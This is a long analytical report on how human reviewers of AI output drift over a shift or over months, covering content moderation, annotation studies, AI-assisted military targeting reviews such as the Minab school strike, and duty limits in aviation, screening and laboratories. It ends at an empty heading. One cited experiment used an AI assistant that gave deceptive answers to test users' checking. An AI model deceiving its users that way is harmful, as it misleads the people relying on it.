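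The emissions experiment tested whether early impressions last. The AI's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and the other seven were the same for everyone. The first three made no clear difference to how people judged the rest. Someone who started with the new reviewer's opinion in the table should expect 92 percent of later figures to be correct after three correct ones, but only 69 percent after three wrong ones. Participants therefore reacted too little to the first three figures, perhaps because nobody told them which figures were wrong.

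Other people do react to errors. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) gave participants questions about videos and an AI assistant they could ask instead of watching. Over three rounds, a growing share went straight to the assistant. But when it began giving deceptive answers in the second round, the share who checked its answer against a short video rose from 7.9 to 15.7 percent.

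### Change within a shift and change over months

Reviewers may approve more nominations as a shift goes on, over several months, or both. Suppose a reviewer approves 10 percent of invalid nominations at the start of the first shift and 16 percent at the end. At the start of the next shift, the rate should be back to 10 percent if the reviewer was only tired, but close to 16 percent if the reviewer has come to trust the software or formed a habit. A rate of 13 percent would suggest a mixture.

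The English breast-screening readers mostly showed the first pattern, recalling more women again after a night away from the screen. Anthropic's testers changed within one session, but nobody tested them again the next day. Yu and colleagues sorted reviews by experience over months, so their averages would mostly hide a change that reset every morning.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. These experiments cannot show how a reviewer will work after six months. A log covering six months can also obscure changes that occur within a single morning.

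When the officers who used Lavender stopped looking for the machine's mistakes, the change was probably the slower kind, which a night's sleep would not reverse.

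## What do content moderation queues show?

Content moderators decide whether posts flagged by software or users may stay on a social network. Their queues resemble target review more than most civilian work does, and their employers can log every decision, but there is little public evidence on whether moderators judge differently later in a queue. The closest studies tested people who label posts or sentences for researchers, and most of the effects they found were small. The companies' own reports are more useful for understanding how employers check large numbers of quick decisions and which habits those checks reward.

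### How the work is organised

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Facebook moderates posts in the European Union. Software removes most violating posts automatically and sends others to a human reviewer. It prioritizes posts that could do the most harm, are spreading fastest or are most likely to break the rules. The reviewer decides and records which rule a post breaks. Meta audits random samples of decisions by the software and the reviewers. It also trains the software on the reviewers' decisions, so reviewers' habits can later affect what the software flags.

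In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU, excluding advertisements and sales listings, and 81 percent of those removals were automated. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from the 6,354 that Euronews (2024) gave for the first half of 2024. Meta cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900, according to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks (2026).

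These figures do not show how fast a moderator works. The 5.9 percent of TikTok's removals that involved a person come to about 1,600 per moderator in six months, or about 13 per working day, but this count excludes posts that moderators reviewed and kept. Meta's report includes neither the time per item nor the reviewers' error rate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish such reports and to include the error rate of their automated systems, according to the European Commission.

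Even the published counts are approximate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with a public database of the same decisions. TikTok's report listed 259 million removals and other measures taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database listed 169 million. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

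### What happens on appeal

Users who challenge a platform's decision often win. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they resolved in the first half of 2025.

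These are not error rates, because people who think they have been treated unfairly are more likely to appeal. Facebook restored 35 percent of the removed posts that users complained about, but on Facebook and Instagram together, users and Meta itself overturned only 4.1 percent of all automated actions. The success of complaints also depended heavily on the reason for removal:

| Reason for removal (Facebook, EU, first half of 2025) | Removed automatically | Restored, as a share of complaints |
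|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |

Complaints succeeded less often for bullying, violence and hateful conduct, where people made most of the removals (a narrow majority for hateful conduct), than for nudity or spam. This may be because people make fewer mistakes than the software, or because whoever hears the complaint makes the same mistake as the first reviewer and leaves the post down.

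### Do labels change along a batch?

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) asked 908 Americans to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The researchers divided 3,000 tweets at random into batches of 50, in random order, and about 15 people labelled each batch. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely to be called hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to be called offensive.

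At the start of a batch, people called about 31 percent of tweets hateful and 59 percent offensive, averaging the estimates for the study's five screen layouts. Both shares fell as the batch went on. If the effect is real, people drifted toward finding nothing wrong, even when judging offensive language, where most of their answers were initially "yes".

The decline may not be real, at least for hate speech. Everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so only 60 different tweets appeared at each position. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if all 44,550 labels were independent, although each tweet received about 15 of them. If the share of people who find a tweet hateful varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 30 points, chance differences between early and late tweets would typically shift the result by about 1.9 points in either direction,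 not much less than the 2.8 points observed. Beck and colleagues warn that faulty randomisation could explain the decline. They also measured how often people applied a label, not how often they were right.

The order of questions about a single tweet made a larger difference. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people called 46.6 percent of tweets hateful when asked about hatefulness first, but 39.3 percent when asked about offensiveness first. A reviewer who checks a nomination's identity, location and current use might likewise answer differently depending on which check the screen shows first.

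*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports that crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, stayed consistent throughout their time on a task. But these workers could stop whenever they liked, and moderators and target reviewers often can't.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether the preceding answer affects the next one. They controlled for the correct answer, or for the average rating where there was no correct answer. In two tasks with two possible answers, workers tended to avoid repeating themselves:

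- When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, a "true" lowered the odds of another "true" by 16 percent.
- When they judged which of two events came first, the same answer became less likely by 43 percent, again measured in odds. A worker who would otherwise choose each answer half the time would repeat it only 36 percent of the time.

These figures are for workers who were right at least 60 percent of the time. The effect was not detectable when all workers were included, possibly because some gave the same answer to everything.

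In a third task, workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, and each rating moved slightly *toward* the preceding one. Among good workers, this effect was about three times as strong in the first third of a 100-item batch as in the last third.

Adding more workers did not remove the bias, because they all saw the translations in the same order. With one worker's scores, translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one. With the average of 15 workers' scores, the gap was still 0.12. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend giving each worker a different random order, so that the biases cancel out. If workers share an order, two of them may agree partly because the same preceding translation biased both their scores.

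### What an agreement score rewards

Employers often don't know the right answer for a given decision, so they may measure agreement between reviewers instead. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024), a study of moderation on the discussion site Reddit, treats agreement between moderators as a sign that a decision follows the community's rules. This is reasonable for a single post that several people have judged independently, but agreement can reward carelessness when it is used as a target for a reviewer's overall performance.

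Suppose three reviewers each judge the same 1,000 nominations, 100 of which are invalid. The first has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a neutral criterion, and catches 84 percent of the invalid nominations. The second is equally sensitive but has a higher criterion (c = 1), and catches half. The third approves everything without reading it. Their employer scores them by how often they agree either with the machine, which nominated all 1,000, or with another reviewer who judges the same files independently.

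| Reviewer | Invalid caught, of 100 | Agrees with the machine | Agrees with a neutral second reviewer | Agrees with a second reviewer who has the higher criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral criterion | 84 | 77% | 73% | 79% |
| Higher criterion | 50 | 93% | 79% | 91% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 77% | 93% |

The reviewer who catches the most invalid nominations gets the lowest score in every column. If the second reviewer has the higher criterion, a reviewer who approves everything scores better than one who is just as strict and accurate as the second reviewer, because two people who both make occasional mistakes will sometimes disagree. The table assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but they would probably struggle with the same difficult files, which would raise agreement between reviewers who read them.

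The overall share of correct decisions can be misleading even when an employer knows the right answers. Trujillo and colleagues list YouTube's figures for its automated moderation of users' posts: an accuracy of 98.9 percent but a *recall*, the share of violations the system found, of 0.15 percent. If both figures describe the same posts, about 1 percent broke the rules, and a system that removed nothing would have been just as accurate. The recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way.

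Reported accuracy can also change with the method of counting. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2 percent accuracy for its moderation in the first half of 2025. For the second half, it used the EU's new common template and reported 91.8 percent for automated moderation.

An employer could instead measure the two kinds of mistake separately, then average the share of valid nominations approved and the share of invalid ones rejected. The first reviewer would score 84 percent, the second 74 and the third 50. The employer would need to know the correct decisions, either from a careful re-examination or from test cases placed in the queue.

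A small random audit would rarely include enough invalid nominations to measure accurately what share of them reviewers catch. Of 100 audited decisions, about ten would concern invalid nominations, and the measured share would typically be off by about 12 percentage points. An auditor could therefore easily miss a fall from 84 to 70 percent between the start and end of a shift.

### Attempts to make the queue easier

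Some experiments have changed what moderators see, mainly to protect their mental health. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that rewrites hateful comments in milder language. Participants took longer, and their measured fatigue did not change. The study also cites evidence that commercial moderators often prefer a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, because the mild ones take more thought and time. Capping the number of items would therefore be a poor way to limit workload if one batch contains mostly clear cases and another mostly borderline ones.

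In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook and Cai (2022) had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented posts and showed them pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks. The pictures did little to relieve stress. The researchers think accumulated negative emotion cancelled most of the benefit, since people who had worked longer as moderators reacted more negatively. These results concern how moderators feel, so they don't show whether distressed moderators make more mistakes.

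### From posts to targets

| | Content moderation | Target review |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of mistaken flags | Unknown for the human queue | About 10%, according to the Lavender testimony |
| Time per item | Missing from Meta's report | 20 seconds for one step, according to one officer |
| Feedback | Audits and users' complaints | A reviewer may never learn the outcome |
| Appeal | Open to the author of a removed post and to someone who reported a post that stayed up | The person targeted cannot appeal before a strike |
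| Reversibility | The platform can restore a post | Nobody can reverse a death |
| Distress | Frequent exposure to violent or abusive material | Depends on the material, and on knowing that approval may lead to a death |

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates that about 91 percent of its enforcement actions on Facebook worldwide were correct by mid-2026. This is close to the 90 percent accuracy reported for Lavender, but it describes actions already taken by software and people together. The flags that reach moderators could be mistaken much more often, because the software handles many of the clear cases.

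The largest difference between content moderation and target review is that platforms can correct mistakes later. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints on Facebook and Instagram, and Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, accepts disputes about posts removed up to six months earlier (*Transparency Report*, 2026). A platform can therefore accept some careless first decisions. An army that approves targets at a similar pace cannot correct its mistakes this way, so the speed of moderation is no precedent for target review.

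It is also hard to predict from content moderation whether any drift in target review would be towards approval or rejection. The people who labelled tweets became slightly less likely to call one hateful. They may have grown reluctant to accuse anyone, and a target reviewer with the same tendency would be less willing to confirm that a person is a militant and more likely to reject the nomination. Or they may have grown less willing to look for problems, in which case a target reviewer would overlook flaws in the nominations and approve more of them. The results fit either explanation because the labellers were not reviewing a machine's conclusions.

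The warning about agreement scores applies to both content moderation and target review, because it depends only on one answer being much more common than the other. It matters more in target review. A user whose post is removed has a reason to complain, which reveals some mistakes even if the audit misses them. An army has to look for wrongly approved nominations itself, and they would make up only about 2 percent of approvals by the reviewer with the neutral criterion.

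Giving a second reviewer the files in a different random order takes little effort and would keep the two reviewers from sharing order effects. The benefit may be small, since opposite reading orders made no detectable difference in English breast screening.

The way software sorts a queue could also hide drift. Meta's system prioritizes posts that are more likely to break the rules, so moderators may remove fewer posts later in a queue because the later cases are weaker. If targeting software likewise puts its most convincing nominations first, a careful reviewer's approval rate should fall during the session, and a steady rate would be a sign of drift toward approval.

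## What has been measured among military operators?

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of order effects in target review, which would give officers a long series of nominations with known answers and compare their early mistakes with their late ones. Surveys have asked drone crews about tiredness and boredom, but people who feel tired do not necessarily make more mistakes. No public study seems to link imagery analysts' errors to their time on shift. The closest military evidence on performance over a watch is still the British wartime report in which radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes.

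Newer experiments measure how much people follow a machine's advice about killing. Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists of counts of civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven's introduction there, and an investigation of one disastrous strike in Iran.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which people played a drone operator advised by a robot. Each of the 12 rounds had four steps:

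1. Eight grey images flashed past, each for about two thirds of a second. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians.
2. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried.
3. The robot gave its own opinion, which was random and contradicted the participant half the time.
4. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

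The participants did not know that the advice was random, and nobody told them during the task whether their answers were right.

| | University participants | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 135 | 423 |
| First answer right | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answer right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

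The university participants' figures imply that they gave up a right answer about 53 percent of the time and a wrong one about 72 percent, so they did not follow the robot blindly. The online group's accuracy of 41 percent fits poorly with the other results. Holbrook and colleagues report that this group also gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. If so, its accuracy should not have fallen below about 45 percent.

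The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answer in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking, human-like robot and in 65 percent with a machine that only displayed text, which is more like a targeting screen.

Holbrook and colleagues did not analyse order effects. Their statistical models include the robot's answer and the participant's first answer, but not the round number. The experiments do show that people can defer heavily to a machine within twelve decisions, which is too soon for fatigue or months of habit to play a part.

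The task differs from target review in two important ways. Participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished, whereas a reviewer can reopen the file. They also answered before the machine did, while a reviewer sees the machine's conclusion first. Participants did not have to be soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not model real military procedures.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had officers judge a series of AI target nominations. The closest study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), tested 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 of them worked with a robot adviser and 21 with a human adviser in command exercises that included checking targets. Each cadet then judged a single dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice, once without advice and twice with it.

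After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share who changed was almost the same with the robot adviser (49 percent) as with the human adviser (48 percent). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

Every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, so Tossell and colleagues could not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of its place in the sequence. They also had no group that answered three times without advice, and some cadets may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. The cadets faced the dilemma only at the end of the three months, so the result does not show whether the robot's influence had grown.

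### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths in war, published a comparison of US strikes in Somalia. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) divides the strikes at December 2017, because Manson's book reports that Maven's image-recognition software arrived at a Somali airbase that month. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

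| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths tripled mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, a difference that chance could easily produce.

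The counts are uncertain. Airwars compiled its Somalia records from official statements, news reports, social media and internal military documents, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars' older summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, while the new comparison has 104 in four years, so it must include weaker or revised reports. US forces had confirmed only five deaths.

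The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve them. The Intercept (2025) attributes a tripling of attacks to the looser rules and does not mention Maven.

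One strike from the later period shows how hard it is to isolate the software's effect. In 2018 a US drone killed at least three civilians in Somalia, including a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. The Americans had mistaken the two for one adult man, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023), and were acting under the loosened rules. The Intercept (2023) blames confirmation bias, the habit of looking for information that supports existing beliefs. Neither account establishes whether Maven played any part in the strike.

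Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures are no better evidence that Maven increased it, and they are even less informative about reviewers. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the software. The data don't include rejected nominations, review times or the order of cases. Even a strike that killed civilians may have hit a valid target, in which case the mistake was in the estimate of civilian harm.

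Maven's early performance might also have made rejection the usual decision. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain. If most of the boxes on the screen were wrong, an analyst would have rejected most of them. But it is unclear whether the figure applies to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

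### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials' figure of at least 168 deaths.

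The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported. The most detailed account comes from unnamed officials involved in the investigation, who told reporters about a series of failures:

- **Old intelligence.** The main military database still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. One analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system with no connection to that database.
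- **Little time.** The order for an overwhelming first day shortened the time for settling on targets. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the list-making that had once taken hours.
- **Misplaced reliance.** Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.
- **A missing check.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection units, which left Central Command's team with one person instead of ten. Nobody from the team looked at the site. Their review was optional but had become routine.

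The outdated record is the best-established cause of the strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Central Command, in an early assessment, also blamed the record and said the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials at the time called the strike human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

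None of this establishes an order effect. The published accounts do not include how many files the reviewers had already handled, how long they spent on this one, or what they opened. Because the database was wrong, a reviewer who compared the nomination only with the database would have approved it at any point in the session, while one who looked at a recent satellite image had a good chance of noticing the school. Fatigue or drift could have mattered only if someone was checking images earlier in the session and had stopped by the time the Minab nomination came up.

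### Would military conditions make order effects stronger or weaker?

Military review has several features that the civilian studies in courts, banks and hospitals lack. Some should protect against order effects and others should make them worse, but hardly anyone has measured either effect.

Rational inattention predicts that people put in more effort when mistakes have worse consequences, so reviewers of lethal nominations should tire or drift less. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which is a sign of such caution. But asylum judges' previous decisions still influenced their next ones, despite the serious consequences. Reviewers may also see danger in rejecting a nomination as well as in approving it, because a wrong rejection can leave an enemy free to attack.

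Two reviewers in the same chain may both get worse at the same time. Suppose each rejects 84 percent of invalid nominations when fresh and 50 percent late in a shift, and either can stop a strike. Of 100 invalid nominations, one reviewer alone would let through 16 when fresh and 50 late in the shift. Two reviewers judging independently would let through about 3 when fresh and 25 late in the shift. The pair makes fewer errors at both times, but its errors increase more than eightfold over the shift, while the single reviewer's roughly triple.

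In English breast screening, reversing the second reader's order made no detectable difference, so this shared decline may be small. A long chain of reviewers can also do harm because each person may assume that someone else has made the check. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to identify old intelligence seem to have made that mistake about software.

A legal adviser who examines a file afresh should catch some wrong approvals, whatever their cause, but legal advisers do not see every file. The only evidence that they catch any comes from Cox, the former military lawyer, who recalls that his objections averted several strikes. No published figures show how often legal advisers stop a strike or whether they do so less often late in a shift.

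Nobody has measured how pressure from commanders affects approvals. Demands for more targets should make reviewers less willing to reject a nomination. An officer who had used Lavender described such pressure, and the officials who investigated Minab blamed the rush before the first day. Constant pressure would raise approvals throughout a session without producing a trend, so it would look like drift only if it grew, for instance because a deadline was near and the list was still too short.

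Reviewers trust the software more when they never learn about the errors they missed, so their approval rate should rise over weeks or months. Holbrook's participants received no feedback and kept following random advice, but the experiment did not test whether feedback would have stopped them. In Minab, a correction existed for years but never reached the people who needed it.

**Night work.** Sleepy reviewers would probably become less able to tell valid nominations from invalid ones, but they would not necessarily approve more nominations overall. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations in which night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. A former Pentagon official gave a reason unrelated to fatigue: raids often happen at night, when targets are at home with their families. The reviewers may also be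 working during the day, since it is mid-afternoon at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa when it is midnight in Iran.

On balance, pressure and a lack of feedback make drift toward approval more likely in target review than in breast screening. The extra people in the chain should limit how many mistakes end in a strike. Both judgements rest on reasoning and a few testimonies, which is not enough to justify applying figures from any civilian study to target review.

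### The duty to verify the hundredth file

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilians or civilian objects. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty binding on all states under customary law. Many governments take *feasible* to mean practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including the military situation.

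The duty applies to each attack, so an army cannot make up for a careless review of the hundredth file with a thorough review of the first. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for 100 nominations, spends 12 minutes on each of the first 40 and then has two minutes left for each of the remaining 60. The average is six minutes, but the army could not use that average to defend a strike that followed a two-minute check if a longer one was possible.

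An army could answer that it had only ten hours. That argument is strong when troops are under fire and the target will soon move. It is much weaker for a list drawn up before a war, because the commander chose the date and the number of targets and could have postponed the files that nobody had time to examine. Verifying a target is no less feasible just because its file comes late in the queue.

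However, less scrutiny does not automatically break the law. The English screening readers recalled more women at the start of a session without clearly finding more cancers, so some of their early caution added little. Later files are less verified if the reviewer stops opening recent images, as in the imagined case above, but not if the reviewer only drops a check that could not have revealed a civilian target.

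The protocol also bears on the criterion, because it requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, or that a school or house is not serving a military purpose, when there is doubt. A reviewer who demands more and more evidence before rejecting a nomination gradually reverses that presumption.

A UN fact-finding mission applied the duty to Minab and concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It found that this failure "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told reporters that it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check may therefore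 have been feasible before the war, although nobody has shown that it would have caught this error.

The duty applies to everyone who plans or decides on the attack, including the commander as well as the tired reviewer. A commander who knows that scrutiny declines during a shift, and could prevent this by shortening the list or having the late files reviewed again, has a feasible precaution available.

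## Do duty limits, rotation and batch caps help?

A commander who wants late files to get as much scrutiny as early ones could limit how long reviewers work, how long they look at a screen without a break, or how many nominations each reviewer decides. Airlines, airports and laboratories already have such limits. Strong evidence shows that people need sleep, but much less evidence supports the exact numbers in most of the rules.

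| Work | Main limit | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| US airline pilots | 9 to 14 hours on duty, depending on start time and number of flights | Up to two extra hours after unforeseen events; cargo flights |
| EU baggage screeners | 20 minutes of X-ray images, then at least 10 minutes without | Periods when images do not arrive continuously |
| US staff who examine cervical slides | 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours | Higher limits with machine assistance; some slides count as half or not at all |

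### Hours on duty

Under *Table B to Part 117* of the US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), pilots who start between 7 a.m. and noon may be on duty for 14 hours if they make one or two flights, but only 11.5 hours if they make seven or more. Those who start between midnight and 4 a.m. may work nine hours, however many flights they make. The eCFR's *Cumulative limitations* also cap duty at 60 hours in any seven days and 190 in any 28.

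The US Federal Aviation Administration announced these limits in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012). It regulated the things that tire most people, so the limits apply even to a pilot who feels fine. Pilots must also have the chance to sleep for eight uninterrupted hours before duty. A pilot who will not get that chance must tell the airline and may not report for duty.

If something unforeseen happens before takeoff, the pilot and the airline may agree to extend the duty period by up to two hours. The FAA's *Request for Legal Interpretation of 14 CFR § 117.19(a)(1) and (2)* (2017) explains that a pilot can use an extension of more than 30 minutes only once before a 30-hour rest. The FAA also says that a five-minute traffic delay does not justify two extra hours.

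Crews on certain emergency and government flights may exceed the limits when nobody can relieve them, but only until they reach the nearest place where they can rest or hand over. The eCFR's *Emergency and government sponsored operations* requires the airline to report any substantial overrun within ten days and to correct causes within its control. An army could adopt the same arrangement for reviewers, letting a commander keep them working in an emergency but requiring the commander to record the overrun and deal with its cause.

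Cargo flights are exempt, although cargo airlines may choose to follow the rules. In a new economic analysis, the FAA (2014) estimated that including cargo flights would cost about $452 million and bring benefits of $3 million to $10 million. Cargo pilots presumably get just as tired, but a crash would usually kill fewer people on board. An army that made a similar calculation for target review would have to count the harm to civilians from wrong approvals as well as its own spending on extra reviewers.

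Air traffic controllers and military aircrews have duty limits to prevent fatigue. Under 14 CFR 65.47, a US control-tower operator may work no more than ten hours in a row, except in an emergency. US Air Force flying rules normally require 12 hours off before a crew's duty period, with time for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. These rules do not automatically cover intelligence analysts who review target nominations.

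### Sleep loss and night work

The evidence for rules on sleep is much better than the evidence for most claims about decision fatigue. In *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) tested the hand-eye coordination of 40 people, once while keeping them awake and once while giving them alcohol. After 17 hours awake, people did about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as with a level of 0.10 percent, which is above the legal driving limit in most countries.

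The effects of short nights also accumulate. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) restricted people's sleep for two weeks. Those who slept six hours a night or less became as impaired as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep, but they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. An army therefore cannot rely on reviewers to report when they are unfit to work.

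Supervisors may not be able to fill that gap, because it is harder to check whether someone is alert than whether they had time to sleep. The FAA considered requiring airlines to evaluate crews for fatigue, but dropped this and another proposal as too costly or impractical.

Shortening an ordinary day shift may help much less. The Swedish triage nurses' ratings hardly changed between the start and the end of a shift, so there is little reason to expect a large benefit from sending rested reviewers home after six hours instead of eight. Night shifts and long deployments are a greater concern. An army with staff in several time zones could send nominations to reviewers in places where it is daytime.

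### Twenty minutes at the screen

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous work on X-ray images of cabin baggage, after which they should look at no images for at least ten minutes. The same rule covers checked baggage. In both cases, it applies only when images arrive without interruption.

The 20-minute limit on continuous baggage screening is meant to prevent a vigilance decrement, but Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes*, point out that it is a precaution without clear evidence behind it. They had airport security officers search simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Both groups maintained their performance for the full hour, and their performance did not differ. The share of bags that contained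 a threat did change the officers' criterion for reporting one.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues then ran a four-month field study with X-ray screeners at an airport, reported in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). One group screened for 20 minutes at a time, while the other could continue for up to 60 or stop earlier. The researchers measured detection with the images of fake threats that airports routinely insert to test their staff, and the two groups did equally well.

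Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, who review the study, report that it had only 22 screeners, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Screeners who could choose when to stop also felt more engaged.

Detection fell over time when the bags came quickly, so an army should control the pace of target review as well as the length of a session. A 20-minute limit would help little if a reviewer had to decide on 60 nominations in that time.

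Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that breast-screening readers should choose their own breaks and be able to examine up to 200 women's mammograms in a row. Target reviewers under pressure from their superiors may still need a fixed limit to protect them, even if 20 minutes is not a meaningful threshold.

### One hundred slides a day

Staff in medical laboratories search cervical samples for abnormal cells, and most of the slides are normal. In 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff had missed cancers, Congress passed a law that led to a daily limit. Under the current rule (42 CFR 493.1274, in the eCFR), a person may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work, and must take at least eight hours to examine 100.

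People who spend fewer hours on slides get a proportionally lower limit:

maximum number of slides = 100 × hours spent examining slides / 8

Someone with eight hours may examine up to 100 slides and someone with four hours up to 50, so the average is at least 4.8 minutes per slide in both cases. Without this link to time, a person could rush through 100 slides in the morning and still comply.

Laboratories may not treat 100 as a performance target. A supervisor sets each person's limit based on the quality of their work and reconsiders it at least every six months. To check that quality, a qualified colleague re-examines at least 10 percent of the cases the person judged negative, including some from patients with a higher risk of cancer, before the laboratory reports the results. When the laboratory finds a serious abnormality, it must re-examine that patient's normal slides from the past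 five years.

A colleague could re-examine a random tenth of the approved nominations before any strike. This would catch at most about a tenth of the wrong approvals, so it would be more useful for setting each reviewer's personal limit than for stopping individual mistakes.

The slide limit has several exceptions. Some samples from other parts of the body count as half a slide if the cells cover no more than half of the slide. Supervisors who also screen slides do not have to count those that somebody has already examined. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* describes higher limits for people who use image-assisted screening machines. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed 200 slides a day with the first such machine in 2003, and 170 with a competing machine in 2008. For New York, Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) gives a lower limit of 80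 gynecologic slides.

| Limit per day | Average time per slide over eight hours |
|---|---|
| 80 (New York) | 6 minutes |
| 100 (federal) | 4.8 minutes |
| 170 (machine-assisted) | 2.8 minutes |
| 200 (machine-assisted) | 2.4 minutes |

Such different limits suggest that nobody knows at what number accuracy begins to fall. It is also hard to tell how many cancers the federal limit has helped to catch, because it applies to every US laboratory and operates alongside the rechecks and personal reviews. It does at least prevent extreme workloads.

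The laboratory machine helps people find abnormal cells, which are the problem they are looking for. Targeting software is used to find reasons to nominate someone or something, so the reviewer still has to search for reasons to reject the nomination. An army therefore has a weaker case than a laboratory for letting reviewers work faster on the grounds that a machine has already done part of the job.

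### The cost of shorter shifts and more breaks

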